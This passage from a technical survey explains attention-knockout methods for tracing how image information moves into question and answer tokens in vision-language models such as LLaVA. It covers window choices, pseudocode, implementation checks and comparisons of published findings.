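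| From the bottom up to layer *l* | 0–10 | for *l* = 12 and above | the last layer at which enough information can still cross |
| All layers | 0–39 | always | none, only whether the model needs the edge at all |

Blocking single layers gives the finest resolution, but it misses transfers that the model can make up for at other layers. Blocking from layer *l* onward finds the transfer at layer 5 and misses the one at layer 12, while blocking from the bottom up does the reverse. Running both gives the range of layers where the transfers occur.

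Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention edges from layer *l* onward in InternVL2-76B. The model's scores rose steeply as *l* moved from 20 to 40, and blocking only above layer 40 hardly mattered. Every run that left layers 20–40 open also left the lower layers open, so the researchers tested whether layers 20–40 were enough by blocking all the others. The F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.81, about the same as when blocking had almost no effect, so access in those layers was sufficient for describing photographs. The unmodified model may not rely on them in the same way, since the model may reroute information when other layers are blocked.

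Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that blocking groups of four layers in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 did more damage than blocking single layers, especially when the task was to name the objects. Blocking groups of six also amplified the effect. The researchers suggest that the models accumulate information about an object over several layers. Redundancy would produce the same pattern, as in the bus example, where no single layer is necessary. Groups with fixed boundaries can also split a transfer. If it takes place at layers 7 and 8, groups covering 4–7 and 8–11 each block only half of it.

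### Sliding windows

A centred window avoids fixed boundaries by moving one layer at a time. For an odd width *k*, the window around layer ℓ in a model with *L* layers covers

$$\max\left(0,\ \ell - \tfrac{k-1}{2}\right) \ \text{ to } \ \min\left(L-1,\ \ell + \tfrac{k-1}{2}\right)$$

With *k* = 9, the window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6–14. The window centred on layer 0 covers only layers 0–4, because there are no layers below it. The knockout is therefore weaker at either end of the curve, where it blocks attention in fewer than nine layers.

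Using windows also blurs the curve. If layer 10 alone were essential, every window containing it would do damage, and the curve would dip from centre 6 to centre 14. If layer 0 alone were essential, the dip would run from centre 0 to centre 4. A dip therefore marks the centres of harmful windows, which are not the same as the layers where information moves.

Some windows start at the plotted layer rather than being centred on it. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues switched off whole modules from layer ℓ to layer ℓ + 8. The result for layers 6–14 appears at layer 6 in that plot, but would appear at layer 10 in a plot with centred windows. Readers could easily mistake this four-layer shift for a difference between mechanisms.

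### How much the window size matters

Zhang and colleagues tested windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 15 layers on LLaVA-1.5-13B, using questions that offer a choice between two attributes, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. The values below show the largest drop in the probability of the answer for four of these widths, and are approximate readings from the paper's plots and text.

| Window | image→question | question→last |
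|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 20% | 2% |
| 3 layers | 50% | 6% |
| 7 layers | 70% | 25% |
| 15 layers | 70% | 60% |

The general pattern stayed the same at every width. Question→last mattered in the middle layers, image→question mattered in the lower layers, and image→last had no clear effect. But with single-layer blocks, question→last would have looked almost irrelevant. Its effect seems to be spread over many layers, so no single layer is essential.

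The size of a drop therefore depends heavily on the window, and drops measured with different widths are not comparable. Even the same width covers different fractions of models with different depths. Nine layers are 23% of the 40 layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B but 28% of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Geva and colleagues partly adjusted for depth by using a narrower window in GPT-J than in the deeper GPT-2.

Wider windows also merge separate effects. The image→question curve has two dips in the lower layers, which gradually become one as the window grows. For example, if information crossed only at layers 2 and 10, a five-layer window would give dips at centres 0–4 and 8–12. A nine-layer window would give dips at 0–6 and 6–14, which touch. A 15-layer window would block both transfers at once from centre 3 to centre 9, so the dips would overlap.

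Zhang and colleagues explain the merging in the same way. They attribute the deeper drops to the larger number of blocked edges, which makes it harder for the model to put its input in context. This doesn't establish how much of a deep drop comes from lost image information and how much from general disruption. It makes sense to use a wide window to test whether an edge matters and a narrow one to locate the effect, and to publish both curves.

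### A run in pseudocode

The procedure below blocks chosen edges during prefill. `readers` and `sources` are lists of positions, and `layers` is the schedule.

```
function run(input, readers, sources, layers):
    X = input vectors for all positions
    for layer in 0 ... L-1:
        for each head:
            S = Q · transpose(K) / sqrt(head width)
            S = S + causal mask
            if layer is in layers:
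                for r in readers, c in sources:
                    S[r, c] = -infinity
            A = softmax of each row of S
            head output = A · V
        X = rest of the layer, computed as usual
    return word probabilities at the last position

p1 = run(input, readers, sources, no layers)[answer]
for centre in 0 ... L-1:
    window = max(0, centre-4) ... min(L-1, centre+4)
    p2 = run(input, readers, sources, window)[answer]
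    record 100 · (p2 - p1) / p1
```

For image→last, `readers` contains only the final input position. Slides by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues show that in their study this position is part of the role marker for the model's turn.

A full trace of one question in LLaVA-1.5-13B takes one normal run and 40 runs for each of the three edges, or 121 in total. Tracing 1,000 questions takes 121,000 runs. Blocking the edges doesn't make these runs faster, because the model still computes the blocked scores before discarding them.

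### Prefill, generation and cached states

Edges from image to question exist only during prefill. If a researcher blocks them then, the cache stores the altered question states and every later answer token attends to those, so no further masking is necessary.

The cached keys and values must come from the blocked run. If a researcher blocks image→question attention at layers 0–9 but reuses the cache from a run of the unmodified model, the question's cached states will still contain the image information that the block was meant to keep out.

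In their tests with follow-up questions, Osaka and colleagues deliberately left an indirect path from the image to the new question. They processed the first turn, including the image, with no attention blocked and kept its cache, then blocked only the new question's access to the image tokens. The model could still get image information from the text of the first turn, so their blocked condition is not the same as having no image.

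During generation, the score matrix has one row, for the newest token, and a column for each cached position. The code must apply the mask again at every step to keep answer tokens from attending to the image. A mask built only for the full prefill matrix would stop working after the first answer token.

Some systems also split prefill into chunks, and Osaka and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens in some runs. If positions and rows are numbered from zero, position 600 is row 88 of the fifth chunk. The mask must therefore use positions in the whole input, not row numbers in the current matrix.

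Starting the block at the wrong position can also cause errors. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so it predicts the first answer token from the last formatting token. If the block begins at the first answer token's own position, the model still has direct access to the image when it predicts that token. Osaka and colleagues therefore define their cutoff by the token being predicted. With a cutoff of 32, the model has direct access to the image while predicting the first 32 answer tokens and loses it from the prediction of token 33 onward. They also count how many responses are long enough for the block to take effect, since a cutoff of 32 cannot change a 20-token answer.

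### Fast attention code and large negative numbers

Most current models use fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention, which compute the scores, softmax and weighted sum in one operation without storing the full weight matrix. Many of these kernels accept a setting for causal masking but no custom mask. The researcher's mask may then have no effect, and the result looks the same as blocking an edge that the model doesn't need.

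Osaka and colleagues used eager attention, a slower implementation that takes much more memory because it builds the whole attention matrix. With 2,880 tokens and 40 heads, one layer's scores come to about 332 million numbers, or 0.66 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Some faster kernels accept a custom mask and are a good compromise for long inputs.

Many implementations use a very large negative number instead of −∞. This works as long as each row has at least one open edge. If a block closes every edge in a row, −∞ produces an invalid result, which is easy to notice. With equal large negative numbers, the softmax instead gives every source the same weight, including blocked sources and those later in the text.

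Code for one model may also need changes before it works on another. The code that Geva and colleagues released attaches its interventions to parts of the network by name, and the names differ even between GPT-2 and GPT-J.

### Blocking single heads

The mask can differ between heads, so a researcher can block image→question in one head and leave the others open. This shows which heads carry the information, but LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so testing every head separately takes 1,024 runs per question for each edge. Heads can also compensate for one another, as layers can.

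Schaumlöffel and colleagues set the entire output of selected heads to zero rather than blocking individual edges within them. They chose the heads by ranking how much each contributed to the answer in a separate test. Removing the highest-ranked heads reduced the accuracy of the models' boxes much more than removing the same number of low-ranked heads. This shows that those heads matter, but not what information they use, because zeroing a head's output removes information from both the question and the image. Blocking only the head's image edges would separate the two.

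Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of four heads shares the same keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and therefore its own scores, so the mask works as before. But erasing the keys or values of the image tokens to block one head also cuts off the other three heads in its group from those tokens.

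### Checking the implementation

A faulty mask often gives a plausible curve, so the code needs tests with known results.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run with an empty mask | the same output as the unmodified model | different kernel, precision or batching |
| Print the attention weights for a blocked edge | exactly zero, and each row sums to one | the kernel ignores the mask |
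| Block image tokens from reading the question that follows | no change | rows and columns are swapped |
| Block from layer 10 onward | identical states in all layers below 10 | an error in layer numbering |
| Use a window wider than the whole model | the same result as blocking all layers | an error at the ends of the window |
| Block all positions after the image from reading it, at every layer | the same output for any image of the same size | an open path or a reused cache |

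The empty-mask test should compare probabilities, not just answers, because small numerical differences may not change the most likely word. In related checks, Osaka and colleagues found that their model generated the same token sequence with and without the cache in all 211 cases. When they fed the model the opening of an answer it had written earlier under the same conditions, it continued identically in all 400 cases.

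Another check confirms the need for a matched baseline. Osaka and colleagues had a test that replaces the cached image states, and they compared ordinary generation with runs of this test that replaced nothing. In one condition, only 68 of 96 token sequences were identical, although 93 of the 96 final answers agreed. Because sequences differed even without an intervention, they compared each replacement with a run on the same path that replaced nothing.

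The last test in the table is stricter than comparing accuracies. If no later position can attend to the image tokens at any layer, swapping a photograph of a red bus for one of a blue bus must not change any output probability, apart from rounding. The two images need the same dimensions because, in some models, image dimensions affect the number of image tokens or the position encodings of the text.

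Accuracy in this condition should also be close to the level without an image. It may not exactly match the result for a black image, because a model given a black image still receives information from it, which may affect its answers.

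## A full trace of LLaVA on short visual questions

Zhang and colleagues traced short questions through the 40 layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B by blocking attention in a sliding window of nine layers and measuring the relative change in the probability of the answer. They concluded that image information enters the question tokens in two stages, first from the whole image and then from the objects that the question mentions. In the middle layers, this information then moves from the question tokens to the last position. Later experiments support the transfer from the relevant objects but cast doubt on the earlier transfer from the whole image.

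### The six types of question

The name of each type combines the form of the question with its subject, such as an attribute or a relation.

| Type | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | choose between two attributes | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? |
| ChooseCat | choose between two kinds of object | Which piece of furniture is striped, bed or door? |
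| ChooseRel | choose between two relations | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? |
| CompareAttr | say what two objects have in common | What is common to the bike and the dog? |
| LogicalObj | say whether certain objects are present | Are there either women or men that are running? |
| QueryAttr | say where an object is, with no options given | In which part of the image is the dog? |

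Each type has between 570 and 1,000 questions, all of which the model answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues left out plain yes/no questions such as "Is the apple red?" because they considered these too simple. QueryAttr contains only questions about location, so its results may not apply to open questions about colour or material.

### What the last position reads

Blocking question→last lowered the probability of the answer for all six types, mainly in the middle layers. The largest drop was about 30%, for ChooseAttr. Judging by the plots, the drop was between 14% and 18% for four of the other types and only about 7% for LogicalObj.

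Blocking image→last made almost no difference, apart from a slight drop for QueryAttr. Zhang and colleagues therefore concluded that the image affects the answer mainly through the question tokens. Salazar and colleagues later found that the direct route matters more in some other tasks and models.

Even the largest of these drops would rarely change a confident answer. During a block, the last position can still attend to the question at other layers, and it may receive some of the information through the formatting tokens after the question.

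Zhang and colleagues also blocked the last position from attending to itself, which had a negligible effect. They concluded that the input at that position contains nothing crucial for the answer. The test can't establish that, because the block removes only what the attention heads would have added from the position's hidden state. The hidden state itself remains in the residual stream.

Zhang and colleagues found the same overall pattern in OKVQA and A-OKVQA, two datasets whose questions require outside knowledge as well as the image. In both, image→question mattered in the lower layers and question→last mattered in higher layers.

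### Two dips in the lower layers

Blocking image→question reduced the probability of the answer far more, by about 60% on average when the window was centred on roughly layers 0–4. The drop was largest for CompareAttr, at more than 80%. A smaller drop around layer 10 averaged about 21% for ChooseAttr, ChooseCat, ChooseRel and QueryAttr, and was less for CompareAttr and LogicalObj.

Because the window is nine layers wide, blocking layer 0 alone could be responsible for the entire first dip.

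Zhang and colleagues also cut the object patches and the other patches separately. Cutting the other patches caused most of the first dip, with drops of roughly 40–70% depending on question type. Cutting the object patches caused most of the dip around layer 10.

The evidence for a separate transfer from the objects is weak for two of the six question types, CompareAttr and LogicalObj. When Zhang and colleagues cut the object patches off from one part of the question at a time, the largest drop was about 30% for ChooseRel, but only 3% for CompareAttr and less than 2% for LogicalObj. LogicalObj questions ask whether something is present, so they may have few relevant patches to cut, especially when the answer is no. That doesn't explain the small drop for CompareAttr, which asks about objects that are in the picture.

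### Inside the question

In ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, the last position relies mainly on the options in the question. Blocking its attention to the rest of the question had little effect. The other words still affect the answer through the options, which take in information from them in lower layers before passing information to the last position. Blocking this earlier transfer lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 20% for ChooseAttr and 10% for ChooseCat.

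Image information also reaches the correct option. In ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, blocking the correct option's attention to the image around layer 10 considerably lowered the probability of the correct answer, while blocking the incorrect option's attention did not. For the question about the door, the word "wood" may therefore combine information from the earlier words and the image, which may then pass to the last position. Image information may also reach the word "metal", but the test would detect this only if it affected the probability of "wood".

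In ChooseRel, most of the image information around layer 10 went to words other than the options and the object names. In CompareAttr, LogicalObj and QueryAttr, the last position received little information directly from the object names. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these names influence the answer indirectly, through other words.

Blocking attention to a larger group of positions can lower the probability of the answer less than blocking attention to part of that group. For ChooseCat, blocking the last position from attending to the correct option lowered the probability by up to about 40%, but blocking it from attending to the whole question lowered it by about 14%, probably because this also removes the incorrect option, which competes with the correct one. The size of a drop therefore does not measure how much information an edge carries.

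### When the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the answer at the last position without blocking anything. They used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$P_N^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(E h_N^{\ell})$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last position *N* and layer ℓ, and *E* is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for each word. The result estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

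The answer first appeared in lowercase. Its probability rose sharply around the middle layers, from near zero to between about 20% and 70%. The rise came after the dips for image→question, while the last position was still taking in information from the question. The lowercase form then faded to nearly zero, and the capitalized form replaced it after about layer 20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model determines the answer's meaning before its written form.

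*VisiPruner* reports a similar sequence for a question about the text in a photograph. By layer 25, the logit lens gave "Lux", the start of the shop name "Luxmi Jewellers". In the highest layers, it gave "The", the first word of the full sentence the model then wrote.

The logit lens can show an answer later than it becomes available, because an earlier hidden state may contain the answer in a form that the final matrix can't decode. The sharp rise therefore shows that the answer is present by that layer, but it may have arrived earlier.

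### Replacing the image with captions

To compare images with text, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with dense captions, which are short descriptions of many parts of a picture. They gave these to Vicuna-1.5-13B, the text-only model from which LLaVA-1.5-13B was built, and tested it on two of the tasks.

The last position again received information from the question mainly in the middle layers. But it also received information directly from the captions in the lower layers, whereas it had received hardly any directly from image tokens. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the separate stages that Geva and colleagues found when text models recall facts.

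The comparison changes both the model and the input. LLaVA's training adjusted the weights it inherited from Vicuna, so the difference could come from that training rather than from the change of input. Giving the captions to LLaVA would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Removing the image from the upper layers

If the model has finished using the image by the middle layers, deleting the image tokens after that should not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which also has 40 layers. They removed the image tokens from the last 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers and measured accuracy on the six types of question. Removing them from the last 20 layers left accuracy intact and reduced running time by about 40%.

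Removing the image tokens gives stronger evidence than the image→last knockout because it blocks every path from the image at once, including any through the formatting tokens, and its effect is measured in accuracy. For these questions, the upper half of the network can work from the image information already in the text positions.

LLaVA-1.5-7B still needs the image after the midpoint of its 32 layers, at least for some questions. *VisiPruner* removed the image tokens from this model and measured accuracy on all of GQA. Accuracy fell from 61.95% to 59.13% when the tokens were missing from layer 20 onward, but hardly changed, at 61.91%, when they were missing from layer 26 onward. Zhang and colleagues selected question types that the model usually gets right, which may account for some of the difference between their results and these.

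### The other three LLaVA models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the trace on three other models, each with 32 layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the same sequence of effects, but its first dip was much smaller than the 13B model's, and blocking attention to the patches outside the objects also did less damage. The two models have the same image encoder and similar training data, so a large early effect is not necessary for answering these questions.

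LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, which encodes the image at a higher resolution, again had two dips. In Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B, blocking image→question produced only one visible dip. Zhang and colleagues still saw two stages when they separated the object patches from the rest. The object patches mattered less than the rest in the lowest layers and more in the layers that followed.

The effects in this last model were small. Blocking question→last lowered the probability of the answer by at most about 10%, and by 2% for LogicalObj. Separating the patches lowered it by at most about 2% for LogicalObj and 4% for CompareAttr. Without confidence intervals, such small differences are weak evidence for two stages. The logit lens also gave a different result, with no lowercase answer before the capitalized one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the line break at the start of this model's replies prompts a capital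 letter.

### Does the whole image come first?

The unequal size of the patch groups could explain part of the first dip. Blocking the image in the lowest layers could also disturb the computation in general. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 spreads its attention over nearly all image tokens in the early layers. A knockout shifts all of that attention to the text, which could harm the answer even if the image provided nothing useful at those layers.

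*VisiPruner* tested this by moving all the attention on the image to one randomly chosen image token. The text tokens could no longer take in information from 575 of the 576 image tokens, but the total attention on the image stayed the same. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, with layers numbered from 1.

| Layers changed | Unmodified model | Image blocked | Attention moved to one image token |
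|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 61.95% | 57.41% | 61.98% |
| 1–7 | 61.95% | 57.18% | 61.51% |
| Middle layers | 61.95% | 51.73% | 49.42% |

In the lowest layers, one random token was enough to undo almost all the damage, so the question tokens evidently needed something to attend to rather than the details of the whole image. In the middle layers, the same change made accuracy even worse, so the model needed information from particular patches there.

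The first layer seems to matter most. Blocking all image tokens there lowered an average score over four benchmarks and two LLaVA-1.5 models from 72.6 to 65.2. Blocking them in layers 2–7, where the formatting text at the start of the prompt could absorb the attention instead, lowered the score only to 72.1. *VisiPruner* attributes this to the value vectors, which differ greatly between image and text tokens at the start of the network. A problem confined to the first layer would also explain why Zhang and colleagues' first dip covers windows centred on layers 0–4.

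This test doesn't rule out an early transfer of image information. Each image token contains some information about other patches, so even a single one may give a rough impression of the scene. The later layers also remained open, so the model could have collected any image information it had missed earlier. But the experiment does show that a large drop after blocking attention in early layers is poor evidence of an early transfer.

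One result from Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain this way. When they cut only the other patches, leaving the object patches available to receive attention, the probability of the answer still fell by roughly 40–70%. By contrast, *VisiPruner* blocked the 90% of image tokens with the least attention in layers 1–2, and the average score fell only from 72.6 to 71.5. Zhang and colleagues used wider windows and a more sensitive measure, which may account for the difference, but neither study tested this.

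The object patches may also be a poor substitute for the tokens that normally absorb attention. These visual sink tokens are mostly in the background, and Kang and colleagues found that they emerge in the early layers. Cutting the patches outside the object therefore usually removes the sinks too. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test without the patches that had unusually large encoder vectors, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the sinks. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model largely ignores those patches and uses different tokens as sinks.

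Losing the sinks can't be the whole explanation either. *VisiPruner* blocked the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in the first two layers, and GQA accuracy stayed at 62.0% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and fell only from 63.3% to 63.2% in the 13B model. The models seem able to use other image tokens in place of a few missing sinks, but this may work less well when most of the image is missing too.

Other researchers believe that the early transfer is real. *LLaVA-Mini* concludes that text tokens take in visual information in the early layers, partly because attention is spread widely there. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (2025) uses saliency, a measure of how strongly each attention link affects the output. It finds strong interactions between image and instruction tokens in the lower layers and proposes that most visual information moves there. Neither finding separates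 the content of the image tokens from their role in absorbing attention. *LLaVA-Mini* also measured performance after dropping image tokens at different layers, but dropping a token removes both its content and its role in absorbing attention.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the ten most likely words at each question position in the final layer with and without a block on image→question. The overlap fell most when the block was in the lower layers. This confirms that an early block changes the question tokens, but either missing image information or a general disturbance could cause this change.

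The first dip is also in probability, not accuracy. In *VisiPruner*'s test on the smaller model, blocking the image in layers 1–2 lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. This is not directly comparable with the 13B model's average probability drop of 60%, but it suggests that many answers can stay correct despite an early block.

A direct test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' early knockout with the same questions and windows, but move the attention to one image token instead of blocking the whole image. If the first dip disappeared, the dip in the original experiment would mostly reflect disturbed attention. If most of the dip remained, the case for an early transfer from the whole image would be much stronger.

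## How the transfer differs between tasks

Zhang and colleagues mostly traced questions that name an object in the picture and ask about one of its properties. Other researchers have studied tasks in which the model must name the object, recall a fact about it, draw a box around it, relate it to another object or choose between two descriptions. Their results suggest that the transfer happens in different layers and, for naming, takes a different route. Some of these differences come from the tasks and some from how each group intervened.

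### Naming an object

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name objects in photographs. They wrote 100 questions that did not mention the object, such as "What is on the bed?", and began the model's reply with "It is a". They blocked the last position from attending to the object's image tokens, sometimes together with one or two rings of neighbouring tokens. In a separate condition, they blocked its attention to all the other image tokens.

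The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy without a block.

| Image tokens cut off from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 100 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 82 |
| The object and one ring | 100 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 89 | 67 |
| The object and two rings | 100 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 91 | 68 |
| Everything except the object and one ring | 88 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 82 |

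Neo and colleagues conclude that the model takes object information directly from the image tokens in the middle-to-late layers. In Zhang and colleagues' trace, however, blocking image→last made almost no difference. The form of the question may explain the contrast. "What is on the bed?" contains no word for the object being asked about, so no token in the question is an obvious place to store the object's identity.

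But the direct route carries only part of the information. Blocking it for the object's tokens and one ring of tokens around them, at every layer, still left two thirds of the correct answers intact. In another test, Neo and colleagues removed the information altogether by replacing the same tokens with an average image token before they entered the language model. That made 87% of the correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens changed none. Blocking the direct route therefore made fewer than half as many answers wrong as replacing the tokens did.

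The rest of the information must have taken other paths, and the experiment left several open. The question tokens and the words "It" and "is" at the start of the reply could still attend to the object. Later image tokens could also have picked up information about the object and passed it on. Neo and colleagues never blocked image→question, so their results show that the direct route contributes, but not that it contributes more than the text-mediated one. Salazar and colleagues later tested both routes on questions of this kind.

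The sample is also too small to locate the effect precisely. With about 100 questions, the 82% for layers 15–24 has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. It clearly differs from the 100% for layers 1–10, but perhaps not from the 89% for layers 21–31. The windows also overlap, so a transfer at layers 15–20 would lower accuracy in both the third and fourth windows.

Object information may transfer late partly because the object's image tokens become more word-like in the upper layers. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens of 170 photographs with larger objects. At the layer with the most matches for each photograph, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the object's name. This layer was usually in the upper quarter of the network, somewhat above the window where blocking attention hurt performance most.

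Blocking the background tokens in layers 1–10 made 12% of the correct answers wrong, which Neo and colleagues attribute to losing context from the wider scene. The cause could equally be the disturbance that *VisiPruner* found when it blocked image attention in the lowest layers.

### Recalling a fact about a pictured person or thing

Some questions require knowledge that the picture doesn't contain. Basu and colleagues adapted earlier work on factual recall to such questions in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024). According to Neo and colleagues' description of the results, LLaVA retrieved information from layers 1–4, whereas a text-only model used layers 4–7. The results also suggested that a fixed subset of late image tokens might hold a summary of the picture.

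Neo and colleagues tested the summary hypothesis on their own questions. They blocked the bottom row of image tokens from attending to the other image tokens, and accuracy did not change, whether they blocked attention in any one window of layers or in all layers at once. LLaVA can evidently name an object without assembling a summary in the bottom row. But the result might differ for factual questions, and the bottom row may already contain information about the whole image when it leaves the encoder.

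*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) compares how a model answers factual questions about a subject when the subject is named and when it is pictured. Its dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two questions about each subject. Each question has a version that names the subject ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and a version that comes with a picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"). The comparison includes only subjects that the model can name from the picture.

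| Model | Subjects recognised | Accuracy with picture | Accuracy with name | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

Each of these gaps is far too large to be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues attribute them to the network's limited depth. Given a picture, the model must recognise the subject before it can recall the fact. If recognition lasts until the middle layers, only the upper layers remain for recall. When the name is written out, recall can start near the lowest layers.

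This would fit the findings of Geva and colleagues on text models, where early feed-forward networks add facts about a subject to the last token of its name. An identity that reaches the text at layer 18 arrives after those layers. It also fits that the models often gave the subject's own name when asked for the subject's spouse or parent.

Cohen and colleagues used interchange patching to find out when recognition ends. They asked the model to identify the subject of one picture, then replaced the hidden states of its image tokens at a chosen layer with those from a run on a picture of another subject. In a test that mixed types of subject, such as a basketball player and a logo, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the new subject every time when they patched any layer up to 14. The answer switched back to the original subject at about layer 20. In LLaVA-MORE-8B, the switch came at layer 17 with the SigLIP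 encoder and layer 24 with CLIP.

The layers up to 14 had therefore not determined the answer, but some information about the original subject may still have passed from the image to the text in those layers. Stronger information from the new image could have overridden it later. Cohen and colleagues accept this possibility, so recognition and recall could run in parallel.

They also ran a knockout on LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking every text position, including generated tokens, from attending to the image. When they blocked from a given layer through the last, naming collapsed if the block covered at least the upper half of the network, but blocking only the last third had little effect. The effect changed most steeply as the starting layer moved between 15 and 20. When they blocked from the first layer up to a given layer, naming worsened gradually over the early layers and collapsed once the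 block reached about the middle of the network.

This decline can be uneven. In one series of replies, the model still named LeBron James when the block reached up to layer 10. At layer 19 it described a basketball player without naming him, and at layer 21 it described a man in a suit. It named him again at layer 22, but not after that. For a photograph of Donald Trump, the name disappeared much earlier, at the fifth step, so a single picture doesn't reliably show where the transfer happens.

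Blocking attention in the lower layers also hurt the model's performance, so the study's abstract goes too far when it places meaningful transfer only in much deeper layers. Some of that harm may have come from disturbing the model's processing rather than from losing image information. The study ran the knockout on the naming question, not the factual questions, so the results can't show when the model needs the image to recall a fact.

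### Do too few layers remain for recall?

If this explanation is right, subjects that the model recognises early should have a smaller gap, because more layers remain for recall. Cohen and colleagues tested this by freezing the image tokens, copying their states from an early layer into all the following layers up to about layer 20. This stopped the language model from processing the image tokens any further, but the text could still attend to them. In LLaVA-MORE-8B, freezing from layer 0 preserved the correct name for almost half the subjects with SigLIP and over 30% with CLIP. The encoder's output already contained enough information to identify these subjects.

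They then compared subjects whose names survived freezing from one of the first five layers with subjects that needed more processing.

| Encoder of LLaVA-MORE-8B | Recognition | Accuracy with picture | Accuracy with name | Gap in points | Picture accuracy as a share of name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | early | 26.0% | 44.2% | 18.2 | 59% |
| CLIP | late | 19.2% | 34.7% | 15.4 | 55% |
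| SigLIP | early | 23.4% | 41.7% | 18.3 | 56% |
| SigLIP | late | 16.8% | 33.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The gap in points was slightly larger for subjects recognised early, the opposite of the prediction. The last column, calculated from their figures, supports the argument a little more, because the model retained access to a slightly larger share of its knowledge when it recognised the subject early. But more than 40% of that knowledge remained inaccessible even then, so late recognition can't be the main cause of the gap.

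Cohen and colleagues respond that the identity may be present in the image tokens early but not reach the question tokens until the middle layers. The patching results make this explanation plausible, which would place the delay in transfer rather than recognition, but the freezing experiment doesn't test it. A better test would block attention to the image tokens from successive layers onward while the model answers the factual questions, then compare the layers needed with those needed for naming.

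Comparing models doesn't show what causes the gap either. LLaVA-1.6-34B has a smaller gap than the 7B model, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to its greater depth, but it is also larger and from a later generation. Qwen2-VL has the smallest gap, and they attribute this to its training, which also updated the vision encoder. The models also answered questions about different sets of subjects, because each recognised different ones. On paintings, Qwen2-VL did better with the picture (44.5%) than with the title (27.6%), probably because the picture helped it guess.

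### Drawing a box around an object

To locate an object, the model has to convert the object's position in the image into coordinates. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared this task with naming objects in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, using 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. The model either drew a box around a named object or listed all visible objects from a fixed set of categories. The researchers excluded any object that a model still reported after they had painted over it.

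Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention to the object's tokens four layers at a time. In the LLaVA models, blocking it in the early-to-middle layers hurt performance most, and blocking it in later layers had little effect. Naming and drawing relied on the same early layers, but drawing also relied on some layers above them. The researchers infer that the model first identifies the object and then locates it.

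Their work on single attention heads supports this order. They took a head's output from a run with the object present and inserted it into a run on the same picture with the object removed. In LLaVA, the heads that restored the answer were mostly in layers 11–16 for both tasks, but the tasks shared only two of their ten most important heads. Switching off the heads important for naming also made the boxes much worse, so drawing a box seems to build on identifying the object.

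Two shuffling experiments show that the tasks also need different information from the image tokens. The scores below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The box score averages the success rates at three levels of overlap with the correct box.

| Order of the image tokens | Box score | Naming accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled within the object | 35.3% | 58.4% |
| Shuffled across the whole image | 1.9% | 62.4% |

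The order of the object's tokens made no difference to either task. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues surrounded the object with copies of its own tokens, the predicted box grew to match. The box seems to depend on which positions contain object-like tokens, while the name depends only on whether such tokens are present. A knockout that removes the object's tokens removes both kinds of information.

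The layers where knockout harms box prediction most also line up with where image tokens' positions are easiest to decode. In the LLaVA models, linear classifiers trained to predict each image token's grid position from its hidden state had low accuracy at the input to the language model and peaked around layers 12 and 13. The language model thus seems to compute much of the two-dimensional layout itself, and text positions that read from an object's image tokens before those layers would receive location information that is harder to decode.

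### Relating one object to another

Answering a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" requires only the rough positions of two objects. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compared spatial questions like this with box drawing in LLaVA-1.5-13B, using the same groups of four layers and blocking all positions after the image from attending to object tokens. Blocking layers 16–19 impaired box drawing the most. Accuracy on the spatial questions stayed comparatively stable under most blocks, although blocking several early and middle groups had some effect.

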